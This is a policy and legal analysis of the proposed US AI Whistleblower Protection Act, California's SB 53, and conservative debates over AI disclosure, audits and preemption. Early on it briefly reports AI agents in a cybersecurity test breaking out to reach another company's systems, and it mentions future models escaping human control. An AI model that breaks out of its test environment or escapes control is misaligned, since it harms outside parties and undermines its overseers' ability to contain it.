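The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any business, whatever its size. It would forbid the business to fire, demote, threaten, harass or blacklist them for a protected report, or to discriminate against them in other ways, even after they have left. The official text, US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), defines two kinds of problem that a worker could report:

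- An **AI security vulnerability** is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain an AI system at or near the state of the art.
- An **AI violation** is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill's defining feature to be its protection for warnings about dangers that break no law. In their example, an employee realizes that a model in a cybersecurity test could break out and reach another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. She tells a government body. Existing law might not protect her, but the bill probably would.

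The wording leaves some doubt about whether the employee is protected, because it covers reports about a *failure to respond* to a danger. If she had told her manager and the test had gone ahead unchanged, she could point to a failure. But if she was the first to notice the flaw and went straight to a senator, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

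Judges would also have to decide which dangers are substantial and specific. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. The case of Teresa Chambers, a chief of the United States Park Police, supports them. The government fired her after she told *The Washington Post* that a shortage of officers was endangering the public. In 2008 a federal appeals court told judges to consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. Chambers eventually got her job back.

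That approach suits a warning that thieves could copy a particular model this month. It is less helpful to an employee who thinks that models two generations away may escape human control, because a court could call that danger remote. The Right to Warn letter listed loss of control among its main concerns, so the bill may protect employees who raise some of those concerns much better than employees who raise others.

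The Act would protect a worker who turns out to be wrong if she reasonably believed what she reported. Sincerity alone would probably not be enough, although Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes this as a good-faith requirement. Courts that apply similar laws also ask whether someone with the same training and information could reasonably have believed the report.

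Workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone else in the company with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Internal reports matter because most employees start there. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that some OpenAI staff warned of lax supervision of model tests, and that executives dismissed the warnings to keep releases on schedule. The bill would bar a company from punishing employees for warnings like these if they reasonably believed the company was ignoring a substantial and specific danger.

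The list of recipients leaves out journalists and, apparently, independent evaluators such as METR. The two former OpenAI employees who blamed their October dismissals on their dealings with outside evaluators might have had no claim under the bill, unless a court found that the evaluators worked for the company. The same problem would arise under Dean Ball's system of licensed private overseers, since it is unclear whether a private body with a government license counts as a regulatory agency. Overseers who visit once a year depend on insiders to tell them where to look, so any law that creates such overseers should also protect the insiders who talk to them.

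### An engineer reports badly protected weights

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer discovers that 300 colleagues can copy the weights of its newest model to a personal laptop without setting off an alarm. In January she tells the head of security, who does nothing. In February she writes to one of her senators. On March 1 the company fires her, citing poor performance.

Her report concerns an AI security vulnerability, so she does not have to show that anyone tried to steal the model or that a thief could do harm with it. The Act protects reports to both the head of security and the senator. Even if a system she didn't know about would have blocked the copying, she can still win if her belief was reasonable. But if the weights belonged to a model far behind the state of the art, she would have to rely on the definition of an AI violation and show either a breach of federal law or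 a neglected danger.

She must first complain to the Labor Department, using a procedure the bill borrows from a 2000 law protecting airline workers. That law gives workers 90 days to file, so her deadline is May 30. She has to show that her reports contributed to her dismissal, but not that they were the only reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a worker suing under a financial whistleblower law with the same rules of proof did not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

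These rules matter because companies rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If the bill had been law and had covered her warnings, she would have had to show only that they contributed to her firing, and OpenAI would have needed strong evidence for its own explanation.

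The engineer can sue in federal court and ask for a jury if the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days and she hasn't delayed the case in bad faith. If she filed her complaint with the department on May 30, she could sue from late November.

The bill bars a lawsuit filed more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the worker knew or should have known the relevant facts. An engineer who knows at once why the company fired her therefore seems to have three years to sue. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the limit as six years, and an engineer who relied on that could lose her case. The 90-day limit for complaining to the Labor Department matters most, because she can sue only after filing that complaint. The final version of the bill should state this limit in its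 own text, since few employees would think to look for it in a law about airlines.

**Remedies.** A whistleblower who wins gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. If she earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months, she would have lost $450,000 in salary, and the company would owe her $900,000 plus interest. The text does not mention equity, which often makes up much of the pay at these companies. A court could include lost shares in her compensation, but it is unclear whether the court would have to double their value.

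**Waivers and arbitration.** No contract could remove a worker's rights under the Act. Even if she had agreed when she joined to take every dispute to private arbitration, she could still go to the Labor Department and the courts. Arbitration usually has no jury or public hearing, so this rule would also help outsiders learn about the dispute.

### How California's protections compare

SB 53, which also sets rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, has protected some whistleblowers at frontier developers since January 2026. Its protections are narrower than the federal bill's in most respects but go further on contracts and internal reporting.

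| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Any business | Frontier developers |
| Workers | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | Security lapses, breaches of federal law connected with AI, and neglected dangers | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
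| Required belief | Reasonable belief | Reasonable cause to believe |
| Recipients | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or others who can act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate |
| Enforcement | Labor Department, then federal court | State court |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation and legal costs | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees |
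| Contracts | Cannot waive the worker's rights or force her into arbitration first | Developers may not use contracts that prevent protected reports, and the act has no specific rule on arbitration |
| Anonymous internal channel | None | Mandatory for large developers |

Sayidali and colleagues criticize SB 53 for protecting safety warnings only when the danger could reach its threshold for catastrophic risk. This is a fair criticism of the rule on dangers, but it omits that SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has violated the act. Large developers must follow their published frameworks, which have to cover the theft of unreleased models, so an engineer could report that her employer had broken a security promise even if no catastrophe was likely.

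Her protection on that ground depends on what the company promised. If its framework requires strict controls on who can copy weights, 300 unmonitored accounts clearly violate it. If the framework promises only "appropriate" security, she may have to argue that the weakness creates a catastrophic risk. A vague framework weakens both the developer's duties and its employees' protection.

SB 53 also excludes many people who might notice a problem. An accountant who found an unprotected copy of the weights or a contractor who maintained the servers would probably not qualify, but the federal bill would cover both.

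SB 53 forbids developers to adopt an agreement that prevents a protected report, while the federal bill only makes the worker's rights impossible to waive. SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously, to send them monthly updates on any investigation, and to share the reports with directors and officers at least every quarter. The federal bill has no clause displacing state law, so an engineer in California could use both.

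### Rewards, contracts and public speech

Sayidali and colleagues call Grassley's bill the strongest of the current proposals, but think Congress still has not addressed every pressure that keeps AI employees quiet. They recommend borrowing from other whistleblower laws. Securities law is the obvious source, because Congress strengthened it after Enron's collapse and again after the 2008 financial crisis.

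A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has fined companies for the wording of their agreements even when it had no evidence that the agreements had stopped anyone from reporting. Grassley's bill would let an employee disregard such an agreement, but the company would face no penalty for having her sign it. An employee who didn't know the law, or couldn't afford a lawyer to explain it, might still keep quiet. A fine for the agreement itself would target the practice that led to the OpenAI dispute.

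The SEC also pays rewards. A whistleblower whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The AI bill offers no reward, as Legal 500 notes, although someone who exposes fraud against the government may be able to collect one under the False Claims Act. Rewards would help less in AI than in finance because they come out of fines, and a danger that breaks no law produces no fine. Even 30% of the largest penalty for a single SB 53 violation would be $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo stood to lose.

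A larger omission is that the bill does not protect public speech. Under the bill, OpenAI could not lawfully have taken Kokotajlo's equity because he told a senator about his concerns. But the bill would not have changed the validity of a promise not to criticize OpenAI in a newspaper, so he could still have had to choose between the money and speaking publicly. The bill is also much narrower than the law for government employees, which protected Chambers's warning to a reporter. A company has a stronger claim to secrecy than a police force does, so copying that rule in full would be hard to justify. Congress could instead protect public statements that reveal no trade secrets, as the Right to Warn letter proposed.

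### Trade secrets, leaks and cost

A developer might object that the bill encourages employees to hand over trade secrets. The engineer in the example could report, without revealing how the company trained the model, that 300 people can copy the weights, but other warnings would need technical details. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, which gives companies some protection but could leave some employees unprotected. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not clearly cover someone who reports a danger that is legal. A company could argue that such a disclosure was unlawful and that the bill therefore did not protect it. Extending the 2016 immunity to the dangers the bill covers would settle the question while still requiring confidentiality.

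Security is a more serious worry. An email to a congressional office explaining how to steal a frontier model's weights would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and not all members of Congress have secure ways to receive it. TechNet raised a similar concern about SB 53's disclosures. But financial whistleblower laws have long protected reports to any member of Congress, and without such protection, people outside the company might never learn that the weights are exposed. The government could reduce the risk by setting up one secure office for technical reports, though workers would still need the right to go elsewhere if that office ignored them.

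The bill's likely drawback is its breadth. It applies to any employer, and its definition of AI excludes only common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. Read literally, it would protect a bank clerk who reported that a loan-scoring model broke federal discrimination law. It might even protect a programmer who reported that an AI startup had underpaid overtime, because the startup would have broken federal law while developing AI. A small company could face an expensive lawsuit over a dispute that had little to do with AI safety.

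Supporters can answer that the bill imposes no duty to test, audit or publish anything, and that an employer who doesn't retaliate owes no damages. But an innocent employer would still have to pay lawyers, and under the procedure the bill borrows from airline whistleblower law, a worker who files a frivolous complaint would pay at most $1,000 toward those fees. Congress could limit the clause on federal violations to laws concerning safety and security. Limiting the whole bill to frontier developers would be riskier, because contractors and cloud companies also handle valuable models.

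### The bill in the Senate

Grassley introduced the bill with fellow Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Democrat Elissa Slotkin joined later, according to BillTrack50. The House companion bill, H.R. 3460, has matching protections against retaliation, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Its supporters include Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

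The first endorsements came from whistleblower organizations and AI policy groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and Encode. In a statement from Senator Chris Coons's office (2025), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that employees have firsthand knowledge of practices that may endanger the public. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to Senator Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which had jurisdiction over it (Senator Chuck Grassley's office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Grassley, who introduced the bill, chaired the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a committee vote on it himself. A year after he introduced it, Cassidy's committee had taken no recorded action.

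Grassley then tried two ways to bypass the committee. In June 2026, he and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and much of the argument over its technology provisions concerned exports of AI chips to China.

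In late September he also asked the Senate to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The attempt evidently failed, since Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on November 5, but its account doesn't identify who objected or why. Many other bills failed in the same way before the election. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators from both parties objecting to requests on subjects ranging from children's online safety to federal spending.

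A better-documented objection that month was to a different AI bill. On September 16, Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked Senator John Kennedy's request to advance a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and that he wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Grassley's bill would not require product redesigns, so most of Paul's argument does not apply to it, though a senator with the same concern could object to how many employers it covers.

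The bill will expire in early January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it, and a sponsor would have to introduce it again. Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers of the next Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to push for laws on frontier AI safety and worker welfare, and sees some openings for bipartisan bills. The firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because a Republican president would have to sign it.

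## Why do some conservatives who expect AGI back these rules, and why do others not?

Republicans who disagree about much of AI policy have backed Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill, including Josh Hawley, who wants a far stricter federal AI law, and Jay Obernolte, who wants Congress to override many state AI laws. Conservatives agree much less about mandatory disclosure and licensed private overseers. Those who expect AGI tend to support disclosure and want to try private oversight. Many free-market conservatives oppose both, and many populists find both too weak. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, described lawmakers in September as "all over the map", even within their own parties.

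### Dean Ball before 2026

Ball first became prominent in this debate as a critic of SB 1047. After Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, Ball warned that AI regulation might become "just another … left-wing cause", according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, a conservative educational body on whose board he sits. But on a Lawfare podcast about the veto, he called one part of the bill, transparency about safety plans, "just a good idea in general" for the industry, and said it would also have helped clarify what counts as reasonable care.

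In October 2024, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had risked his OpenAI equity, proposed four transparency measures in an essay for TIME, including legal protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection doesn't seem to have been a priority for Ball since. In June 2026, the host of The Cognitive Revolution listed it among the policies Ball had favored. Ball didn't object, but his answer was about audits and disclosure laws.

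Ball published his framework for private governance in April 2025, then spent five months at the White House, where he was the main staff writer of the administration's AI Action Plan. He later told 80,000 Hours that he was a "regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" but still worried about where the technology was heading. He said he opposed most attempts to control it because they might lock society into a bad arrangement.

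He viewed SB 53 favorably but without enthusiasm. In September 2025 he told Transformer that he was about 75% confident Newsom would sign it by the end of the month. He doubted that it would reassure the public, because he thought the average American would not trust AI companies more after reading how they limit biological risk. He added that this did not mean the bill "isn't worth doing", especially when federal leadership was lacking. In October the newsletter of Project Liberty, which campaigns for a better internet, quoted him as calling SB 53 and its New York counterpart "technically sophisticated".

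SB 813 in its first form came close to his own framework, except that it would also have shielded reckless developers.

### What changed in 2026

By January 2026 Ball was moving toward audits that did not depend on a liability shield. He was one of the many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which deals with outside assessment of safety practices at the leading companies. Gabriel Weil also contributed, although he and Ball disagreed about who should pay for AI harms.

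Ball set out his views most fully in late June, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. By then, the Trump administration had cut off public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, over security fears, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Ball wrote that a testing program the administration called voluntary had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the officials who ran it, knew what a company had to do to get a license.

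He agreed with the administration that something had to be done about catastrophic risk. But he blamed some officials and their outside allies for spending the previous year treating state transparency laws as a bigger threat than catastrophe. He regretted not resisting their advice more forcefully while he was in government.

His proposal had changed too:

| | April 2025 | Autumn 2025 | June 2026 |
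|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Private bodies publish their standards | Federal duty for the biggest spenders on AI research | Federal law modeled on California, New York and Illinois |
| Private overseers | Developers may join, and the overseers write the standards | Not included | Licensed auditors first check developers against their own frameworks |
| Reason to take part | Safe harbor | Not applicable | A legal requirement, a safe harbor, or access to government contracts |
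| Lawsuits over misuse | Blocked for certified developers | Allowed | Allowed unless lawmakers choose a safe harbor |

The safe harbor, the center of the 2025 plan, had become one option among several, and Ball now accepted that government might make certification compulsory. He also expected the market to push developers toward certification, since insurers might refuse to cover those without it. California's enacted version of SB 813 depends almost entirely on such market pressure.

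The change in what auditors check is at least as important. They would start with the frameworks that developers already publish instead of writing the safety standards themselves. Ball acknowledged the criticism that auditors would only be holding a company to its own promises. He answered that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, that developers are currently best placed to write a good one, and that there is not much time. After a few years inside the companies, the auditors might know enough to write better standards, or a government agency might do it, and Ball was neutral about which.

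Ball made this proposal days before starting a job at OpenAI. In *That Untravell'd World*, Ball (2026) announced that he would lead a new policy team there from July 6 and remain a nonresident fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. He supported transparency before taking the job, and compulsory audits would burden his new employer. Readers have more reason to be cautious about his preference for private auditors over a public agency, because the developers also favor that arrangement.

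Ball made these changes because the government had begun to restrict models without rules for doing so. The 2026 break-ins cannot explain the changes, because the public learned of the break-ins only after he had published the proposal.

### Samuel Hammond and the Foundation for American Innovation

Samuel Hammond is an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. He expects AI to transform institutions soon, and he has been more willing than Ball to give government a direct role. In 2023 he called in Politico for a government-led AI safety project modeled on the Manhattan Project.

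In *Ninety-five Theses on AI*, published in his newsletter in May 2024, Hammond argues that most proposed AI regulation is premature or badly designed, but that the government should still watch the few companies trying to build AGI. As a temporary measure, he would identify these companies by the amount of computing their models need, and require safety tests and disclosures from them.

He also wants states to focus on modernizing their own operations and to avoid a patchwork of incompatible safety rules. California's SB 53 contains much of what he asked for, but he did not want states to provide it. He wrote the theses 16 months before Newsom signed the bill, so they show what he thought of such rules but not what he thinks of the law. They contain no plan for licensed private overseers.

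In *What's Up with the States*, a newsletter excerpt published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball complains that state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in a single year, mostly out of an urge to do something about AI. He expected this to continue until Congress set its own framework.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball had already given up on rules like Hammond's computing threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to companies based on what they spend, regardless of which models they build. Ramakrishnan is the Yale law professor who prefers negligence to strict liability for AI, and the two say they may disagree about how strict the rules should be.

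One of their objections to thresholds is that computing is hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and a legislature would have to decide whether to count that computing too, and how to treat training runs that crash and restart. It would be harder to decide what to do if a very large model designs a more efficient training method, and the developer uses it to build a small but capable model that falls below the threshold. Two states could answer these questions differently, so that the same model is covered in one and not in the other.

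A law that instead covered any model with dangerous abilities would give a developer that wanted to avoid the law a reason not to look for such abilities, and the public depends on developers to look. Rules about how people use AI reach too many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before posting a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post.

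Some risks also don't come from any single model. For example, a developer might have an excellent autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of pathogens and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but together they could be. A developer can also fail to guard a valuable algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its security. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure inside the company can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs are different, because a pill usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory.

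Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in revenue. Three invented companies show the difference:

| Company | Must it publish a framework under SB 53? | Does the $1 billion test cover it? |
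|---|---|---|
| Spends $2 billion on research, has trained a model above 10^26, and sells nothing | No | Yes |
| Spends $3 billion and has $8 billion in revenue, but keeps every model below 10^26 | No | Yes |
| Spends $600 million, has $10 billion in revenue, and has trained one model above 10^26 | Yes | No |

The first company is realistic. Ball has pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a startup that says it will release nothing until it has built superintelligence. A revenue test would not cover such a company while it had nothing to sell.

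A developer might try to evade the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already treat affiliated companies as one for some purposes, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers. They admit they have no very good answer for small companies that could one day build dangerous models cheaply. They fear that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty, and suggest investing heavily in defenses.

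The proposal specifies which companies are covered but leaves open what they must do. At a minimum, Ball and Ramakrishnan want meaningful disclosure, perhaps at regular intervals, which would avoid the need to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Stricter versions could include outside auditors, or even inspections like those at nuclear plants. They think a sensible intermediate step is a law that identifies companies by their models but regulates the whole company, which is roughly what SB 53 became.

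### The argument in premises

Ball's position, which Hammond shares in part, can be put as six premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that matches people at most cognitive work may arrive soon, and it may help to cause disasters.
2. Nobody yet knows what good safety rules look like, and agencies learn more slowly than the technology changes.
3. A regulator with power to approve models could be captured by an interest group or used for political ends.
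4. The government and the public nevertheless need to know what developers are finding, before a disaster shows them.
5. Disclosure rules provide some of that information cheaply.
6. Private auditors can check the disclosures faster than an agency could, and with less danger of political abuse.

So the state should require disclosure now, test private oversight, and avoid an agency that approves models.

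The first premise separates Ball from most free-market conservatives. Without it, there is little reason to single out a few AI companies for new rules. The third separates him from people who share his fears but want a government agency to do the overseeing. The fourth and fifth are enough to support disclosure rules, even if he is wrong about agencies.

Private oversight depends on the sixth premise, which has the least evidence. The second premise also counts against private oversight, because if nobody knows what good rules look like, private auditors don't either. Ball replies that private bodies can pay far more than government and buy computing power quickly. These advantages might let them learn faster, but the system would take time to build, as he admits.

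The third premise had its best test in 2026, and the result was awkward for conservatives. In 2024 Ball had worried about regulation as a left-wing cause, but the arbitrary licensing he described in June 2026 came from a Republican administration. He suspected that the administration's poor relations with Anthropic had influenced its decision on Fable. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he would object to a government monopoly on frontier AI under any president, because a small circle of officials working in secret makes worse decisions than a public that can see the problem. The episode suggests that a politicized government could also withhold licenses from auditors it disliked.

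The likelihood of danger also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that an approval agency would save $300 billion if models are dangerous and waste $100 billion if they are not. Disclosure costs $2 billion and has a 50% chance of revealing a real danger in time to set up the agency. Adding audits raises the total cost to $5 billion and that chance to 90%. The table shows the expected gain over doing nothing, in billions of dollars.

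| Chance that models are dangerous | Approval agency now | Disclosure only | Disclosure with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −96 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| 20% | −20 | 28 | 49 |
| 50% | 100 | 73 | 130 |
| 90% | 260 | 133 | 238 |

Doing nothing is best at 1%, building the agency at once is best at 90%, and the middle path is best in between. The argument therefore depends more on uncertainty about the danger than on confidence that AGI is near. Audits also add more at 50% than at 20%, which fits Ball's turn toward them as he became more worried. But the example assumes that officials act promptly on what they learn, and his second premise gives reason to doubt that.

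### Conservatives who want fewer rules

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed in May 2024 that Congress pause new AI regulation for a "learning period". He argues that existing laws on fraud, defective products and discrimination apply to AI, and that legislators should pass new ones only if harms appear that those laws don't cover. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute defended the ten-year federal moratorium on state AI rules that Congress considered in 2025. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute has warned that differing state laws would burden small companies most, because they cannot afford lawyers in every state.

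These scholars disagree with Ball mainly about whether a risk that nobody can yet measure justifies rules in advance, and some of them do consider the possibility of advanced AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, went further and accused Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, of spreading fear to obtain rules that would favor it over startups. SB 53 exempts startups from most of its duties, so this is a weak criticism of that law, though later laws could still hurt startups by lowering the threshold for those duties.

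Private overseers have not won over this side of the right either. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), published on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market in reply to one of Ball's posts, argues that AI consists of several layers that need different treatment, and that many proposals look less precise than their supporters claim once those layers are separated. It also questions whether independent verification organizations would be independent. The first objection applies better to SB 813, which covers AI systems of every kind, than to Ball's plan, which is limited to frontier companies. The second is stronger, given what happened when Gujarat's polluters chose their own auditors.

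The free-market side is divided. The libertarian Reason Foundation praised SB 53 for staying narrow, a view that doesn't depend on expecting AGI. A conservative who thinks some AI law is inevitable may prefer a weak one for that reason alone.

#### Do disclosure rules lead to licensing?

Opponents fear that disclosure rules will lead to stricter ones, because a government that collects information about risk will eventually want to act on it. Events since SB 53 give this fear some support. Illinois added compulsory audits within a year, and Newsom's advisers were soon considering a tested "kill switch" for frontier models. But these California proposals were largely a response to the 2026 break-ins, after which the state would probably have wanted stronger rules even without SB 53.

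Within a few months, the federal government went from almost no frontier AI rules to restricting individual models, without first passing a disclosure law. Ball uses this to argue against the deregulators. He says that people in AI policy spent three years warning officials about the risks so that government would not overreact when the risks appeared. The investor Marc Andreessen blamed those warnings for the crackdown, while Ball thinks the progress of the technology caused it. The episode shows that avoiding disclosure laws does not protect against licensing, though a single case cannot prove that early disclosure prevents panic.

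The complaint that state AI laws form a patchwork is partly out of date. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois are remarkably similar and often have the industry's support. He sees the real patchwork in hundreds of laws on synthetic media and in rules like an Illinois ban on AI mental health services, which might cover a chatbot that answers someone who says he is sad. He said supporters of preemption have mostly attacked the best-drafted state laws. The frontier laws still differ on deadlines and audits, but a company large enough to be covered can afford to handle the differences.

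### Populists who want more

Some conservatives think the middle path requires too little of companies they already distrust. Senator Hawley is the clearest example. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, he joined Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing a federal program to evaluate the risks of advanced AI. Their bill, introduced on the day Newsom signed SB 53, would bar developers from releasing an advanced system without taking part in the program. Hawley also joined Democrat Dick Durbin in proposing a federal right to sue over harmful AI products, which is close to the opposite of a safe harbor.

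Hawley does not share Ball's third premise, or at least gives it less weight. He fears what the companies will do more than what an agency will do. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, goes further. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it, so a company's published safety plan would not satisfy him.

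Populists agree with Ball on some points. They oppose federal preemption that replaces state laws with nothing, and they like whistleblower protection because it gives workers power without requiring anyone to trust the company's own account. It also avoids the argument about agencies, because the Labor Department already handles retaliation complaints.

They would object most to Ball's plan letting companies choose their overseers and perhaps giving them immunity from lawsuits. His 2026 version should be easier for them to accept, because government could make certification compulsory without limiting lawsuits. They would still ask who can stop a release, and his answer is that normally nobody would, except in national security cases.

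### What Republican voters say

Republican voters are closer to the populists than to the deregulators on whether AI should have rules. In a Gallup survey published with the Special Competitive Studies Project in September 2025, respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. About 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats chose the rules, while 9% of all adults chose speed.

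Gallup drew its respondents from a panel that it recruits at random, so the result deserves more weight than an advocacy group's online poll. But the question combines safety with data security, which almost everyone wants, and leaves out who would write the rules and what they would cost. A Republican could choose "rules" while thinking of privacy, and still oppose both SB 53 and a federal agency. The question also doesn't measure support for private overseers, which few voters have probably heard of. The result is good evidence that Republican politicians can support some AI regulation without losing their voters, but it doesn't show which kind to support.

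It also gives little evidence of how much voters care. Ball's remark about biological risk suggests that a frontier safety law may not excite people who worry mainly about their jobs and children. His own draft federal bill included a provision for parents that would require developers of widely used models to publish how they intend those models to behave, what they change for children and how they identify which users are children.

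### Support on principle and support as a price

Ball made that proposal in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, soon after Newsom signed SB 53. The draft text, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), lists its purposes as transparency, a clearer role for the common law, and a three-year national learning period. During that period, states could not enact laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health, but they could still apply their general laws on negligence, consumer protection, civil rights and privacy.

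The disclosure duties would be permanent, but the preemption limiting state laws would expire after three years. Ball called the transparency requirements a modest burden in exchange for preemption and presented the exchange to the industry as a good deal. Taken alone, that sounds as if he supported the requirements as a concession to get preemption.

His record suggests that he also wants disclosure for its own sake. He praised it in 2024 while opposing the bill that contained it, and he thought SB 53 was worth doing even without a federal law. By June 2026 he wanted Congress to adopt the substance of the state laws, and he counted their spread as a success. His plan also kept ordinary lawsuits, so injured people would not lose that remedy as part of the deal.

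The motives of members of Congress are harder to judge. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes congressional Republicans as determined to override state laws such as SB 53, which they have tried to do repeatedly. A legislator who supports disclosure rules only in a bill that also overrides state laws may want the information, or may want to replace 50 possible state laws with one weak federal law. He would vote for the bill in either case, so his vote doesn't show which he wants.

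The terms of the bargain therefore matter more than the motive. For conservatives who support disclosure on principle, the main danger is that Congress could copy SB 53 without adding any way to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is not a conservative group, identifies this danger in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). If Congress also barred states from doing more, Illinois could lose its audits.

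Independent verification could make the bargain fairer. In 2026 Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan included it in their draft Great American AI Act, which Ball called imperfect but very close to his own proposal. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom supports the draft because the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal. Ball and Fathom would get oversight that SB 53 lacks, and supporters of preemption would get a national rule. For a deregulator who opposes independent verification, accepting it to get the national rule is a concession.

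Grassley's whistleblower bill involves no such trade. It doesn't displace state law, so the only thing its Republican sponsors gain from it is protection for whistleblowers.

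## What have federal proposals taken from the two models?

Most of the federal proposals of 2026 would give developers disclosure and outside audit duties and preempt some state rules. None is known to contain the shield from lawsuits that Dean Ball put at the center of his 2025 plan. The most detailed proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would have the Commerce Department license private auditors and would protect the auditors, but not the developers, from some lawsuits. By December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals, and Democrats were about to take control of both chambers.

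### Preemption with nothing in its place

Earlier attempts would have removed state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force solely to contest state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose some funding from a federal broadband program. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that other agencies were to consider withholding their own grants, and that Trump's adviser David Sacks promised to spare state laws on children's online safety.

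An executive order can't override a state law by itself. Federal law displaces state law when Congress says so in a statute or when the two conflict, and no federal statute sets safety rules for frontier models. The task force therefore has to convince a judge on some other legal ground. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said an order "can't block states", and Steve Bannon called it "entirely unenforceable".

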